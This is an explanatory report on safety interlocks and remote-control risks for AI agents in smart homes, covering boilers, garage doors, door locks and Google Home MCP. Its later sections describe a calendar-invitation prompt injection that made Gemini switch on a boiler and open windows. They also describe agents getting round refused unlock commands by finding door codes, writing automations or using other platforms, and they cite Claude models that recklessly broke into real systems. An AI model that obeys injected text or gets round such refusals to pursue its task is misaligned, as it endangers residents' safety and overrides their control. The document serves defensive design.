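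Flame supervision is a class C function because its failure alone can be dangerous, so the hardware rules are strict. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2023) describes US and Canadian requirements, in force since October 2025, for at least two switching elements that can cut power to the fuel valve. One relay with two sets of contacts counts as a single element. One accepted design puts two independent relay contacts in series with a fuse rated at less than 60% of the contacts' operating current, so that a surge should blow the fuse before it can weld both contacts. Certain furnaces may use an external air-pressure switch in place of one element.

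This arrangement lets an agent request heat without giving it direct control of the gas valve. Every request starts the same sequence of checks, even if it comes from an attacker who has hijacked a home assistant. A thousand requests a day will wear out the boiler sooner and raise the gas bill, but neither the agent nor the attacker can skip the purge or hold the valve open, provided that no remote update can rewrite the burner control.

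### Who may clear a lockout

After a failed start, a burner control may try again. A Siemens manual on ManualsLib cites the 2003 edition of EN 676, the European standard for gas burners with fans, for a limit of three restart attempts, each with the complete start sequence. If the last attempt fails, the control goes into lockout and will not restart until it is reset.

The IEC distinguishes volatile lockouts, which end when somebody resets the control or when the power goes off and comes back, from non-volatile lockouts, which end only with a manual reset. An agent with a smart switch on the boiler's power supply could therefore clear a volatile lockout repeatedly, much as a smart plug can reset some cut-outs.

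Repeated resets are dangerous because each failed attempt can leave more unburnt fuel behind, and because the flame usually failed for a reason, such as low gas pressure or a blocked flue. Azbil, a Japanese maker of burner controls, tells users of one model never to reset it remotely, because safety is difficult to check from far away and the risk of explosion is therefore greater. Beckett's *The Development of Modern Primary Controls* describes a "limited reset" on oil burners, which lets the button work only a certain number of times before the control needs a special service procedure. This stops an unqualified owner from pressing the button over and over. It would also stop an AI agent, which has an obvious reason to keep trying if its task is to warm the house and it sees an error message and a reset command.

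The rules on remote resets vary. In Canada, Manitoba Inspection and Technical Services' *Installation of Gas Fired Equipment* prohibits resetting gas equipment after a flame failure from anywhere out of sight of the burner, including through the power supply. But Manitoba exempts certified appliances of up to 400,000 BTU an hour (117 kW) if a qualified person has installed them to current codes. That limit is several times the power of a typical house boiler, so most homes fall under the exemption.

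IEC's wording on manual reset is also looser than the term suggests. A note in the standard says that various electronic devices, including mobile ones, can perform the reset. A tap in a phone app may therefore count as manual, and an agent operating the app can send the same command. US and Canadian rules even allow a timer to perform the reset if the appliance's own standard accepts it. Europe has tightened the requirements for the reset function. BSI's *EN 298:2022 Transition* (2023) lists a new class B requirement, which guards against faults in the circuit or program but cannot establish who sent the command. SIST's *Safety and control devices for burners and appliances* (2026), a draft European standard, has a mandatory annex on reset functions, but its annex on cybersecurity is only informative.

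Many household products already restart themselves. The Emerson furnace control resets after an hour in lockout and then purges for 60 seconds. A boiler whose manual is on ManualsOnline locks out after four failed ignitions, or after losing its flame three times during one call for heat, and also tries again after an hour. With a faulty gas supply, it could fail to light more than 80 times a day without anyone sending a command. Manufacturers evidently consider this safe for small, well-purged appliances, and they may be right. This suggests that a few remote resets add little danger. The protected part of the control must fix the length of the purge, the number of attempts and the wait between them, so that a remote reset cannot change them.

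Some faults need more caution than a failed ignition. Another manual on ManualsOnline describes a household boiler with a flue thermostat that shuts off the gas above 90 °C. After finding the cause, the user must press a button on the thermostat and then another on the boiler. An overheated flue can mean that exhaust gases, which may contain carbon monoxide, are not leaving the house properly, so someone needs to check it. The LMS14, a Siemens control for larger burners, lets manufacturers and technicians restrict remote resets by type of fault. According to its manual on ManualsLib, a lockout persists through a power cut, and the button on the unit clears every kind of lockout, while remote commands clear only some. Technicians with authorised access can turn remote reset on or off separately for four kinds of error, including loss of flame.

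For a house boiler, a reasonable rule would allow one or two remote resets after a failed ignition, then require someone to press the reset button on the boiler. Overheating and flue faults should always require the button. The boiler has to count the resets itself, in memory that survives a power cut, because an agent that restarts or loses its record could otherwise start the count again from zero.

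This rule can cause problems in cold weather, when the owner of a holiday home may be hundreds of kilometres from the button. The burner is safe when it is off, but the house then cools and its pipes can freeze. If a house starts at 18 °C when it is −10 °C outside, and the difference between the two temperatures shrinks by 63% every 40 hours, its rooms reach freezing point after about 41 hours. Pipes in a loft or an outside wall freeze sooner, but there is usually time to send a neighbour or a technician if the boiler reports the lockout promptly.

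### The Nest failure of January 2016

An agent or a bug can also leave a house cold even when the boiler works. In January 2016, Nest Learning Thermostats stopped working in an unknown number of American homes during a cold spell. Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, names Nick Bilton of the *New York Times* as an affected owner. In his account, in NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, he had set the thermostat to 70 °F (21 °C), but his crying baby woke the family at 4 am, when the thermostat was off and the baby's room was at 64 °F (18 °C).

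Matt Rogers, Nest's co-founder, blamed a December software update with a bug that took about two weeks to appear and drained the thermostat's battery. Nest released a corrected version and said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of customers, but the remedy could involve nine steps, including taking the thermostat off the wall and charging it through a USB cable. Owners who were away could not do this. One family that had moved out and left the heating at 60 °F (16 °C) reported that all the pipes and toilets had frozen solid, according to HotHardware's *Nest Thermostats Knocked Offline During Dead of Winter Due to Software Bug*. Nobody appears to have confirmed the cause independently.

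Nest's thermostats already had a lower limit, introduced in an earlier version of the software than the one that failed. Google's *New safety software for the Nest Thermostat* describes a "Safety Temperature", chosen by the owner, at which the heat comes on even if somebody has switched the thermostat off. This limit would have overridden an agent that set the heating to 5 °C or turned it off. But it ran on the same battery as the ordinary control, so the faulty update stopped both in a common-cause failure.

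### Wiring a floor in parallel

Upper limits are wired in series with the heater, but a lower limit has to be wired in parallel with the smart thermostat, so that either device can call for heat. A mechanical frost thermostat can provide this lower limit, using a bimetal strip that closes its contacts at about 5 °C. The boiler will then still receive a call for heat if the smart thermostat is off, hijacked or out of battery. Such thermostats are simple and cheap. Bilton mentions an owner who gave up on his Nest and bought an ordinary mechanical thermostat for about $25.

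The frost thermostat should be able to call for heat but not override the boiler's safety controls. The boiler's flame supervision and high-limit switch remain in series after it, so if the thermostat's contacts stick closed, the house gets too warm and gas is wasted, but the boiler doesn't overheat. The burner runs when either the smart thermostat or the frost thermostat calls for heat and every upper limit permits it.

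Many boilers also have frost protection in their own firmware, which runs the pump or lights the burner when the water inside nears freezing. This protects the boiler, but its sensor cannot detect that a pipe in a distant bathroom is about to freeze. Both kinds of protection need electricity, and a gas boiler also needs gas. In a house left empty all winter, draining the pipes is safer than relying on either.

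A floor of 5 °C protects pipes but not people. The World Health Organization recommends at least 18 °C indoors for most people in cold weather, and Sophos' *Nest smart thermostat glitch leaves cold feet and steaming mad customers* (2016) points out that extreme cold can harm infants and the elderly. A manufacturer cannot fix an 18 °C floor in hardware for everybody, since many people sensibly let the house cool at night or while they are away. Instead, a resident or carer should be able to set a second, higher floor at the thermostat itself, which remote commands could raise but not lower. An agent might still save money by letting the house cool to 16 °C overnight, but only if the resident had allowed it.

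### Beds that depended on a distant server

Eight Sleep sells mattress covers that heat and cool the sleeper with circulating water, and some of its beds also raise and lower the mattress. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, cut the connection between the beds and the app that controlled them. Some owners reported that their beds were stuck at an uncomfortably hot setting, and others that theirs were stuck in a raised position. The company soon made it possible to control the beds from the app directly over Bluetooth.

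An upper temperature limit inside the bed matters because sleepers stay in contact with the bed for hours. In A. O. Smith's table, water at 116 °F (47 °C) takes 45 minutes to cause a permanent burn, and a lower temperature can do the same overnight, especially to somebody whose legs have lost feeling. The limit for a bed therefore has to be well below the limit for a tap. But even with a safe limit, the owners would have been lying on a hot mattress with no way to adjust it except by unplugging it.

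A heated device needs a control that works without the internet, such as a dial or a pair of buttons, and a suitable response when the connection fails. A heated bed should return towards room temperature after a fixed time offline, since a cool bed is rarely dangerous in a heated house. A thermostat should keep following its last schedule.

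## Garage doors that close by themselves

A powered garage door is one of the heaviest moving objects in a house, and a phone app or an AI agent can close it when nobody is watching. IEC's appliance standard exempts door motors from local enabling, as described earlier, but a US federal rule covers them. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (16 CFR part 1211) applies to openers (the motor unit and its controls) made since 1 January 1993 for sale in the United States, in buildings of one to four homes. Its requirements come from UL 325, a standard for powered doors, gates and windows. The rule permits remote closing only if the door itself checks for a person.

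### How a private standard became law

In 1983, after a nine-year-old boy died in Summit, New Jersey, CPSC knew of at least nine deaths in three years. Some children had made a game of pressing the switch and racing out before the door came down, and the door could pin a child who was too slow. CPSC advised parents at the time to stop the game. In *43 Children Die* (1990), CPSC counted 43 deaths between 1982 and June 1989 and urged families to replace openers that did not reverse. By the end of 1990, the confirmed total was 46, all children aged 2 to 14 (CPSC, 1991).

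Congress responded in November 1990 with the *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 1990*, which turned part of UL 325 into law in two stages. Openers made from January 1991 had to meet UL's 1988 requirements, which included reversing within two seconds of touching a block two inches (5 cm) high. Openers made from January 1993 also needed further protection that UL was still developing.

Under the act, when UL notifies CPSC of a revision to the entrapment requirements, the revision becomes part of the federal rule unless CPSC objects within 30 days. Revisions can still take years to enter the rule. UL did not notify CPSC of revisions it published in 2019 and 2020, and the changes reached the federal text only in May 2024, according to CPSC's notice of the amendment, also titled *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2024).

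### What the opener has to do by itself

The first protection works by contact. When a closing door hits something, the opener "shall initiate reversal of the door within 2 seconds of contact with the obstruction", and then return the door to the top. To test this, a laboratory puts a solid object one inch (25 mm) high, half the height of the 1991 block, on the floor, then repeats the process with the object at other heights. The laboratory sets any force adjustment to the most severe position and runs the door 50 times.

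If the contact reversal fails, a timer provides a backup. A door that has not reached the floor within 30 seconds must go back up. Openers that track the door's position must instead reverse the door when its movement differs from the normal pattern. The laboratory tests the backup with the other protections disabled, and the backup must work even if a wire outside the motor unit has broken or short-circuited.

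A garage door that reverses when it hits a block of wood may not reverse when it hits a child. For *Automatic garage door openers* (1996), researchers led by the paediatrician Robert Kriel tested 50 openers, all installed before 1993 according to The Spokesman-Review. When the door came down on a block of wood, 88% reversed, but only 60% did so on a child-sized resuscitation mannequin lying on its back. This is probably because a body gives way under the door, so the motor meets less sudden resistance than it does from wood. The sample is small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

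The second protection, required since 1993, is usually a light beam across the doorway near the floor. If something interrupts the beam, a closing door must reverse and an open door must stay open. The rule also accepts a pressure-sensitive strip along the door's edge, or another device that protects equally well. In one test, a rod 48 mm thick swings through the beam like a pendulum. A uniform rod released as the rule specifies would cross the beam at about 2.5 metres a second and block it for roughly a fiftieth of a second, so the beam should detect a running child's leg. Unlike contact reversal, the beam can trigger before the door touches anyone. But a low beam can pass under a parked car, between the wheels, leaving only contact reversal to stop the door.

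**Checking the beam.** The opener must check that the second device is present and working "at least once during each close cycle". If the device is missing, a wire has broken or a wireless signal has dropped out, a closing door must open, and an open door may not come down more than one foot (30 cm). The untested oven cut-out in the earlier example had a 1% chance of being broken when needed. If a beam failed at the same rate but the opener checked it twice a day, that chance would be less than 1 in a million. This figure covers only faults the check can detect, which do not include a beam at the wrong height.

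The rule allows one other way to close a door whose beam is missing or faulty: a person must keep constant pressure on a control installed within sight of the door. If they let go before the door reaches the floor, the door must go back up. A handheld remote supplied with this type of opener may open the door but not close it. This is the strictest form of local enabling, because permission lasts only while the person presses the control. An agent cannot close such a door unless it has a machine to hold the button down.

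The rule is written for protections that operate frequently. Relays in the protective circuit must survive 100,000 operations, enough for ten a day over 27 years, whereas IEC's minimum for a self-resetting thermal cut-out is 300. If a manufacturer relies on a calculated failure rate, the whole system may have no more than six failures per million hours, or about one in 19 years. Even if every failure were dangerous, that rate would be within the SIL 1 band. UL has since addressed another weak point, the backup battery. According to Intertek, a September 2025 revision requires an opener running on its battery either to reverse properly or to stop working, whether the battery is full or nearly flat.

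These tests cover faults and wear but not tampering, so a smart opener should also keep the reversing logic on a part that remote updates cannot reach.

### Closing the door from another town

CPSC (2015) proposed a section on unattended operation, which is now section 1211.14 of the rule. It allows an opener to close a door with nobody present if the opener meets all the requirements above and several more. The section excludes one-piece and swinging doors because they move through space that a beam across the doorway does not cover.

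Someone must first enable the feature through "one or more intentional actions", such as setting a switch on the wall control. Installing an add-on controller can count as one, so this step may happen only once in the opener's life.

A sound and a flashing light must warn anyone in the garage for "a minimum of 5 seconds before any unattended closing door movement". Pressing any of the door's ordinary controls cancels the closing during the warning, or stops the door if it is already moving.

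The five-second warning gives an adult enough time to step aside or reach for a button. The sound only has to reach 45 decibels at ten feet (3 m), which is quieter than ordinary conversation, so someone using a drill could miss it and would have to notice the light. A toddler may notice the sound and light without understanding them. The warning therefore mainly helps people who could have looked after themselves, and small children depend on the sensors.

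The rule also limits retries. If a protective device reverses the door, the opener may make one more unattended attempt. After two attempts, "the operator system shall suspend unattended operation" until it receives a "renewed, intended input" from a wall control, wireless remote or keypad. The device that sent the unattended command cannot lift the suspension. This is better than the rules for boilers, where a phone app can clear some lockouts. An agent told to shut the garage cannot keep bringing the door down on a bicycle or a fallen child. However, a smart-home hub that imitates the wireless remote's radio signal might lift the suspension with nobody near the door.

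Many owners add remote control to an old opener with a separate controller. The rule prohibits such an accessory from interfering with the opener's protections, and allows one that "only provides a momentary signal (wired or wireless) to start the door". This design is also sound for an AI agent, because the accessory can only do the equivalent of pressing the button, and the opener still controls whether the door keeps moving. However, the same press may open or close the door, depending on the door's position. If the accessory can't determine which way the door will move, it must give the warning before any movement.

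An accessory's safety depends on the opener it controls, but the rule is weaker on this point. A manufacturer can comply either by making the accessory refuse to work with openers that lack the required protections or by printing a label that lists suitable openers. An owner who misses the label could connect an opener from 1985 to a phone. The trade association for door manufacturers also warns that not all third-party devices and apps are certified (DASMA, 2020).

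The law can be this permissive because a garage door, unlike an oven, can detect its main hazard, which is a person or animal in the doorway. Cheap sensors can check for this whenever the door closes, so it matters little whether the command came from the owner, an agent or a thief. But the sensors cover only the doorway, so they wouldn't stop an agent from closing the door while a car engine is running in the garage.

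### Deaths before and after the rule

Two studies allow a rough comparison. *Pilot Impact Assessment of the Inherent and External Entrapment Protection Requirements* (Kapp, 2023) compared the ten years before and after UL published the two-protection requirement at the end of 1991. *Update of Automatic Garage Door and Garage Door Openers Entrapment Incidents* (Hooper, 2003) counted for CPSC the incidents involving children under 15.

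| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal entrapments (Kapp) | 63 in ten years | 20 in ten years |
| All reported entrapments (Kapp) | 104 | 66 |
| Entrapment injuries in a sample of emergency departments (Kapp) | 8 | 24 |
| Child deaths (Hooper) | 51, March 1982 to June 1992 | 4, December 1996 to December 2001 |

Hooper's figures imply about five child deaths a year before the rule and fewer than one a year later. In Kapp's figures, deaths fell by 68%, while reported nonfatal entrapments rose from 41 to 46. This is roughly what one would expect if doors were still hitting people but letting them go. The emergency-department figures rose, which Kapp attributes to growth in the number of powered doors. Entrapments barely changed as a share of all garage door injuries in that sample, going from 3% to 4%.

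The fall in deaths is large and appears in both counts, so the rule very probably saved lives. The number saved is much less certain. Kapp works for the organisation that writes UL 325, and the study's conclusion that incident counts fell by more than half doesn't match the 37% fall in its own table. Both studies draw on death certificates, news reports and voluntary reports, which miss some cases. Congress had also required the industry to run a public information campaign, according to CPSC's *Government And Industry Move To Reduce Garage Door Opener Child Entrapment Deaths*, and warnings to parents may account for some of the fall in deaths.

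Two other factors would make the rule look less effective than it was. More homes got openers during the 1990s, and many old ones stayed in use, since an opener can last 20 years or more. Kapp had no manufacturing dates, so some of the 20 later deaths may have involved openers that the rule never covered. Neither study can separate the effect of the light beam from that of contact reversal, because the two requirements took effect only two years apart.

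Neither study covers closing a door by phone, because both look at a period that ended long before phone control became common. They support the use of sensors but provide no evidence that a five-second warning protects anyone.

Hooper's individual cases show how the protections fail. Among the incidents reported between December 1996 and June 2003, failed reversing mechanisms and broken springs were each involved in two deaths and two injuries. (The categories must overlap, since there were only four deaths in all.) A garage door's springs carry most of its weight, and without them the motor may be too weak to lift the door off somebody, even if every sensor works. In two other cases, someone had mounted the light beam 21 inches (53 cm) above the floor instead of four to six inches (10 to 15 cm). One child died and another was injured. An opener could not have detected this mistake, because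 the beam was working normally over the child's head.

CPSC has long advised owners to test the reversal every month. An agent could remind them, or detect from its records that a door has been reversing more often than usual, but a person has to be in the garage to put an object under the door for the test.

### Opening the door to a stranger

In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of flaws in garage door controllers, smart plugs and alarms made by Nexx, a Texas company. CISA's *Nexx Smart Home Device* rated the flaws 9.3 out of 10 for severity and called them easy to exploit remotely. One was that login details were built into the product, and others let people get past the checks on who was sending a command. The researcher Sam Sabetan had found the flaws in late 2022. An attacker could have opened doors from anywhere in the world, and the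 flaws affected an estimated 40,000 or more devices, according to TechRadar's *Hackers can crack smart garage doors due to this embarrassing security flaw*. SecurityWeek's *Nexx Ignores Vulnerabilities Allowing Hackers to Remotely Open Garage Doors* reports that the company appeared to have ignored repeated attempts to report the problem.

If an attacker had used a Nexx controller to close a door on someone, a modern opener's beam and contact reversal should still have worked, since they don't depend on the controller. They don't prevent an attacker from opening the door, though. Part 1211 treats open as the safe state. A door opens when its beam fails, a remote that isn't allowed to close the door can still open it, and no warning has to sound first if the controller can determine that the door is going up. These rules protect a trapped child, but they also help a burglar. Someone who covers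 the beam's sensor as the owner drives away can stop the door from closing without any hacking.

A sensor cannot determine who has the authority to open an entrance, and the harm here depends on who is outside and whether the owner wants them in. The same flaws affected Nexx's alarms, so one attack could have compromised both the door and the alarm of a household that relied on Nexx for both, which is a common-cause failure.

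A timer in the motor unit could at least limit how long the garage stays open. It could close the door after ten minutes, with the usual warning and sensors, and alert the owner if something blocks the door. A thief could still steal a bicycle within those ten minutes. A locked door between the garage and the house protects the rest of the home, as long as the agent that opens the garage cannot also unlock that door.

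## Door locks and the AI assistants that can reach them

People inside a house must always be able to get out through the front door, but only people the household has authorised should be able to get in. A manufacturer can build the first requirement into the lock's mechanism, but not the second, because no mechanism can determine who is asking.

### Getting out

The International Residential Code, the basis for home-building rules in most US states, requires an exit door that people can open from inside without a key or any special knowledge or effort. A lock that needed an app or a PIN to let people out would not meet this requirement, because a guest woken by a smoke alarm may have neither.

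In a typical smart deadbolt, a motor and an inside knob, called a thumbturn, can each turn the shaft that moves the bolt. A clutch lets a person turn the knob even if the motor has jammed, so no command can keep the bolt in place while someone turns the knob. An attacker or an AI agent acting in error could still send "lock" repeatedly, and the bolt might extend again as the person reached for the door handle. Some locks prevent this by linking the bolt to the inside handle, so that pressing the handle retracts the bolt and holds it back while the person opens the door.

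When the power fails, a fail-safe lock unlocks and a fail-secure lock stays locked. The magnetic locks on many apartment buildings are fail-safe, because an electromagnet on the frame holds a steel plate on the door only while current flows. An electric strike is a powered catch in the door frame, and the fail-secure type needs current to release the door from outside. The inside handle still withdraws the latch by hand, so people can leave during a power cut even though the door stays locked from outside. The bolt of a battery-powered deadbolt stays where it was.

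A magnetic lock has no latch that a handle can retract, so people can leave only if something cuts the current. Where a sensor normally releases the lock, the International Building Code also requires a button near the door that cuts power to the lock independently of other electronics and leaves the door unlocked for at least 30 seconds. This is a hard interlock, because the button works even if the access-control computer has frozen or is under an attacker's control. Wiring the button to an input on that computer would remove this protection without changing how the door looks.

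### The LockState update of 2017

In August 2017, LockState, a Colorado company that sold internet-connected locks, sent one of its models an update meant for another. The locks lost their connection to the company's servers, so LockState couldn't send a correction, and their keypads stopped accepting codes. The mistake affected about 500 customers, many of whom rented out rooms through Airbnb and used the keypads to let guests in without being there. Customers could send the back of the lock to the company for repair, which took about a week, or wait more than two weeks for a replacement.

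LockState's bad update locked out people without a key. It disabled both the keypad and remote control, because the keypad shared its firmware with the network connection. The ordinary key still worked, since the update couldn't affect the metal cylinder, and people inside could still get out. A keypad doesn't need the internet to compare four digits with a stored code. If LockState had put that function on a separate chip, the update would have cut off remote control, but guests could still have used the keypad to get in.

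A lock can also stop working when its batteries run down. Suppose the batteries hold 2,000 mAh and the motor draws half an amp for 1.5 seconds each time it moves the bolt. They would last for about 9,600 movements, or several years of normal use. An agent stuck in a loop that moved the bolt every ten seconds would drain them in a little over a day. A limit in the lock's firmware of, say, 20 remote movements an hour would prevent this, and a key cylinder or an outside contact for a spare battery would let residents in if the batteries ran down anyway.

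### Who may come in

As with garage doors, no sensor can detect who has the household's permission to enter. A camera may recognise a face, but a former partner or a builder who has finished the job may look the same as when they were welcome.

Families also have different rules about who can unlock the door. CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* reports that parents can make children under 13 members of a Google Home household, which lets them unlock the front door when they get back from school. A manufacturer couldn't sensibly permit or forbid that in hardware, so it has to be a setting, which somebody who takes over the right account can change.

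Smart-home companies require a second check beyond the account login. Google's developer policies require secondary verification for any operation that leaves a device less secure, such as unlocking a door or disabling an alarm. The verification can be a PIN or a confirmation on a secured phone. Amazon's Alexa asks for a spoken PIN before it unlocks a door, and Apple's Siri generally requires the user to unlock the iPhone first.

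These checks assume that whoever sends the command can't access the second factor. A PIN is a weak barrier to an agent that can search its owner's messages, because people send door codes to cleaners and house guests. Confirmation on a phone is stronger, provided the agent can't operate that phone. Google also lets developers of cloud-connected devices offer users a way to opt out of the verification once it is set up. The households that find the check most annoying, perhaps because they unlock the door remotely every day, are the most likely to turn it off.

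### Google Home's opening to outside agents

On 16 September 2026, Google opened early access to Home MCP, which lets AI agents from other companies read and control a Google Home. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. A service offers tools, such as one that reads a thermostat and one that changes its setting, and the agent chooses which to use. *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home* (Li, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, Google's own Antigravity, Hermes and OpenClaw among the agents that can connect.

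According to Google's developer newsletter, connected agents can interact with all the devices and event history in Google Home, from cameras to light bulbs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* that early testers had agents summarise footage from several cameras and report what the children did after school. The event history is sensitive because a record of when the lights go on and off shows when nobody is home.

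Few households can use it yet. It is open only to US subscribers to a $20-a-month plan, who also have to create a Google Cloud project and configure the login permissions. Google suggests asking the agent to do this configuration, so the agent may help set up its own access to the house.

Ben (2026), in *Claude darf jetzt das Licht schalten*, reports that Google's Home MCP expressly bars security-critical commands such as unlocking a door, and that rate limits should stop an agent from carrying out large numbers of actions unchecked. The bar probably extends to garage doors. It is less clear whether it covers motorised windows, though a burglar can enter through one.

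Google's *What's new* page says Home MCP lets personal agents interact with a smart home "safely", but the setup guide, in a passage Constantin quotes, warns that connecting an agent can lead to unexpected or undesired behaviour, depending on the agent. Ben reports that Google also advises people who share a home to tell the others about the agent. This is sensible, because an agent that controls the oven also affects flatmates who never agreed to it.

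Google enforces the ban on unlocking as a platform rule in its own service. The lock itself still accepts an unlock command from Google Home, which it has to do so that a child can get in after school.

### Other routes to the same lock

Google's Gemini assistant has had a similar restriction. When Google introduced the extension that lets the Gemini phone app control a home, it said the extension could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors.

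Other platforms leave more to the owner. Home Assistant is open-source software that people run on a computer at home. According to its *Model Context Protocol* page, an AI app such as ChatGPT or Claude can control devices with the tools the owner allows, though some sets of tools work only for administrators. Homey, a commercial platform, also lets paying ChatGPT and Claude users control their homes by chat. Many locks work with several platforms at once, so an action that Google bars may still be possible through another platform.

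| Route to one front-door lock | Does Google's bar on agents apply? | What can still stop an unwanted unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent using Home MCP | yes | Google's service refuses the command |
| Person using the Google Home app | no | the account login, and a second check unless the user has opted out |
| Agent using Home Assistant | no | the tools the owner has allowed |
| Lock manufacturer's own app | no | the manufacturer's login and any second check |
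| Keypad or key at the door | no | possession of the code or key |

An agent can also act through automations, which are stored instructions such as "unlock the door when my phone comes home". The journalist Bhutani connected Claude to a Home Assistant server to check devices, build complex scripts and find errors in configuration files, and the results were better than expected. An agent with this kind of access could write a script today that unlocks the door next week, when no agent is connected. A platform that checks only an agent's direct commands would miss this, so the same restriction must cover every automation that an agent creates, edits or starts. Google says its own automations are for convenience only and not for uses critical to safety or security, but people come to rely on automations that usually work.

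### Instructions hidden in a calendar

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that a stranger could control devices in a home by sending its owner a calendar invitation. They tested Google's Gemini-powered assistants on the web, in the mobile app and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts.

The attack was a prompt injection planted in the event's title. The assistant read that title along with the others when the user asked about upcoming meetings, and it followed the planted instructions when the user then sent a routine reply, such as a thank-you. In separate demonstrations, it switched on a boiler, opened the windows and turned on the lights.

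Google had tried to prevent this kind of spread between services. A central language model, the orchestrator, plans each job and hands parts of it to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home. The specialised agents can't start each other. But the calendar agent has to return its findings to the orchestrator, and these included the planted title. The orchestrator could start the home agent, and did so when the user's next message arrived.

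The attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. Google Calendar has stricter settings that add events only from known senders or only after the user responds, but Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default. A former friend or a colleague might also count as a known sender.

The study covers 14 threats in five classes. Some planted text affected a single conversation, for example by making the assistant read out abuse. Other text could persist in the assistant's long-term memory, or make it delete calendar events, start another agent, or open phone apps to stream video of the user or send out email subject lines. The researchers did not demonstrate all 14 threats themselves. They relied on someone else's earlier work for disinformation stored in memory, and they described how an email worm could spread but did not release one.

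They rated each threat by its likely harm and by how easy it was to carry out. Ease was the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Opening the windows scored 3 for needing only a laptop, 2 for needing a computing graduate's skill, 3 for working at any time, 2 for needing an email address, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare, and 2 for depending on something users do often. The average was 2.5, above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". The overall risk was critical because an open window lets in burglars and cameras, while the boiler's risk was high. Ten of the 14 threats were rated high or worse.

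The ratings depend on the equipment as well as the attack. Nassi and colleagues gave the boiler the same moderate safety score as the lights, which is reasonable if the boiler's thermostat, cut-out and relief valve all work. The same invitation could start a fire if it targeted a smart plug with a fan heater connected to it.

The demonstrations also don't show how often the attack succeeds. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses another of the study's attacks, says that asking about calendar events can activate the planted text but "isn't guaranteed" to do so. An attacker can make up for this with little effort by sending invitations to more people.

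### Google's fixes and the remaining risk

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix the problems. In a statement for the paper, Google said it had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its live products.

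Nassi and colleagues also suggest stopping the assistant from starting other agents after it has read outside material, unless the user confirms. Another defence they suggest is planning the response twice, with and without the outside material, and checking with the user when the plans differ. If the user asks about next week's meetings and only the plan made with the outside material opens a window, the difference would expose the injection. However, many useful requests would also produce different plans. If an owner asks the assistant to warm the house before the next meeting at home, the plan has to depend on the calendar.

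Combining such defences lowered the researchers' risk rating for the window attack from critical to medium and for the boiler attack from high to low. The researchers based these ratings on estimates of what an attacker would need and did not attack a defended system. The new average score for ease of attack is 1.17, just under the 1.2 threshold below which an attack counts as "unlikely". If an attacker could prepare in a few weeks instead of several months, the average would rise to 1.33 and the window attack would be rated high risk. Attackers' tools have improved considerably since 2025, so the lower estimate deserves little weight today.

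### Mistakes, injections and an agent's own persistence

An agent may send a wrong command for different reasons, and a platform rule works better against some than others.

**An honest mistake** happens when the agent misunderstands the user or the house. The agent might unlock the back door when the owner meant the back gate, or turn on a plug whose name no longer matches what is plugged into it. An agent that has made a mistake isn't trying to get round a refusal, so barring the command is usually enough, provided the devices are labelled accurately. Google's developer policies give the example of a space heater that its manufacturer has presented to the platform as a dimmable light, which a rule against starting heaters would not cover. Google may remove such a product.

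An attacker who injects an instruction can read the platform's documentation and plan around its restrictions. If unlocking is barred, the attacker can try a window or have the agent write an automation. The attacker may also ask for something that looks harmless, such as sending a door code to a new cleaner. Barring unlocking still helps, because it removes the easiest attack and forces the attacker to find one that works in a particular house.

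**The agent's own pursuit of a task** can lead it to bypass a lock restriction even without an attacker. Suppose an owner asks an agent to let a plumber in at noon, and Home MCP refuses the unlock command. A persistent agent with access to the owner's email and web browser might look for the door code or log in to the lock manufacturer's website. Each step would serve the owner's request, and the owner might even be grateful, but the agent could let in someone other than the plumber.

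There is evidence that current models can behave this way in other settings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those cases.

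These incidents took place in hacking exercises, where breaking in was the assignment, so they don't show how often a household agent would try to get round a refused door command. They do give reason to doubt that an agent will stop when it has reason to think it is going too far. For a lock, it is safest to assume that the agent will try every route its permissions allow, so the owner should keep door codes and the lock manufacturer's login out of any account the agent can read.

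### Rules for permission and limits for force

A platform rule can use information that no part inside a lock has. Google's service can identify which agent sent a command and whose account it used. The operator can apply a new rule overnight to millions of installed locks, which matters when somebody publishes a new attack. Platform rules can also take some account of a device's surroundings. Google's policies, for instance, forbid integrations that let people control a pool cover from inside the house, presumably because they might not see a swimmer.

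But the rule doesn't cover other ways to reach the lock, and it can't make up for a limit the device lacks. Google asks developers of products that may get dangerously hot, such as cooking appliances, for a safety certificate from UL or a similar body, so it relies on the appliance to contain its own heat.

A hard interlock can't decide who deserves to come in, but it can let the household switch off remote entry altogether. The motor in a simple smart lock runs on direct current and turns the other way when the current reverses. A diode, a part that passes current in only one direction, can sit in the motor's circuit so that the motor can lock the door but not unlock it. A small switch on the inside of the door bypasses the diode when the household wants remote unlocking. With the switch off, no agent, stolen password or faulty update can make the motor open the door. (Some locks turn the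 motor back to a neutral position after each movement, so they would need a different circuit.)

Residents could leave the switch off overnight, when everybody is home and few people need to unlock the door remotely. The thumbturn and the key would still work. During the day, the household could turn remote unlocking on and rely on the platform's rules, with the owner confirming each visitor on their phone. An agent could check a plumber's appointment and show the owner the camera picture, but the owner would still have to approve the unlocking. For regular visitors, a keypad code that works only on Tuesdays between two and four limits the damage if the code leaks, and the household doesn't have to give the agent permission to unlock anything.

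## Robot mowers and household robots

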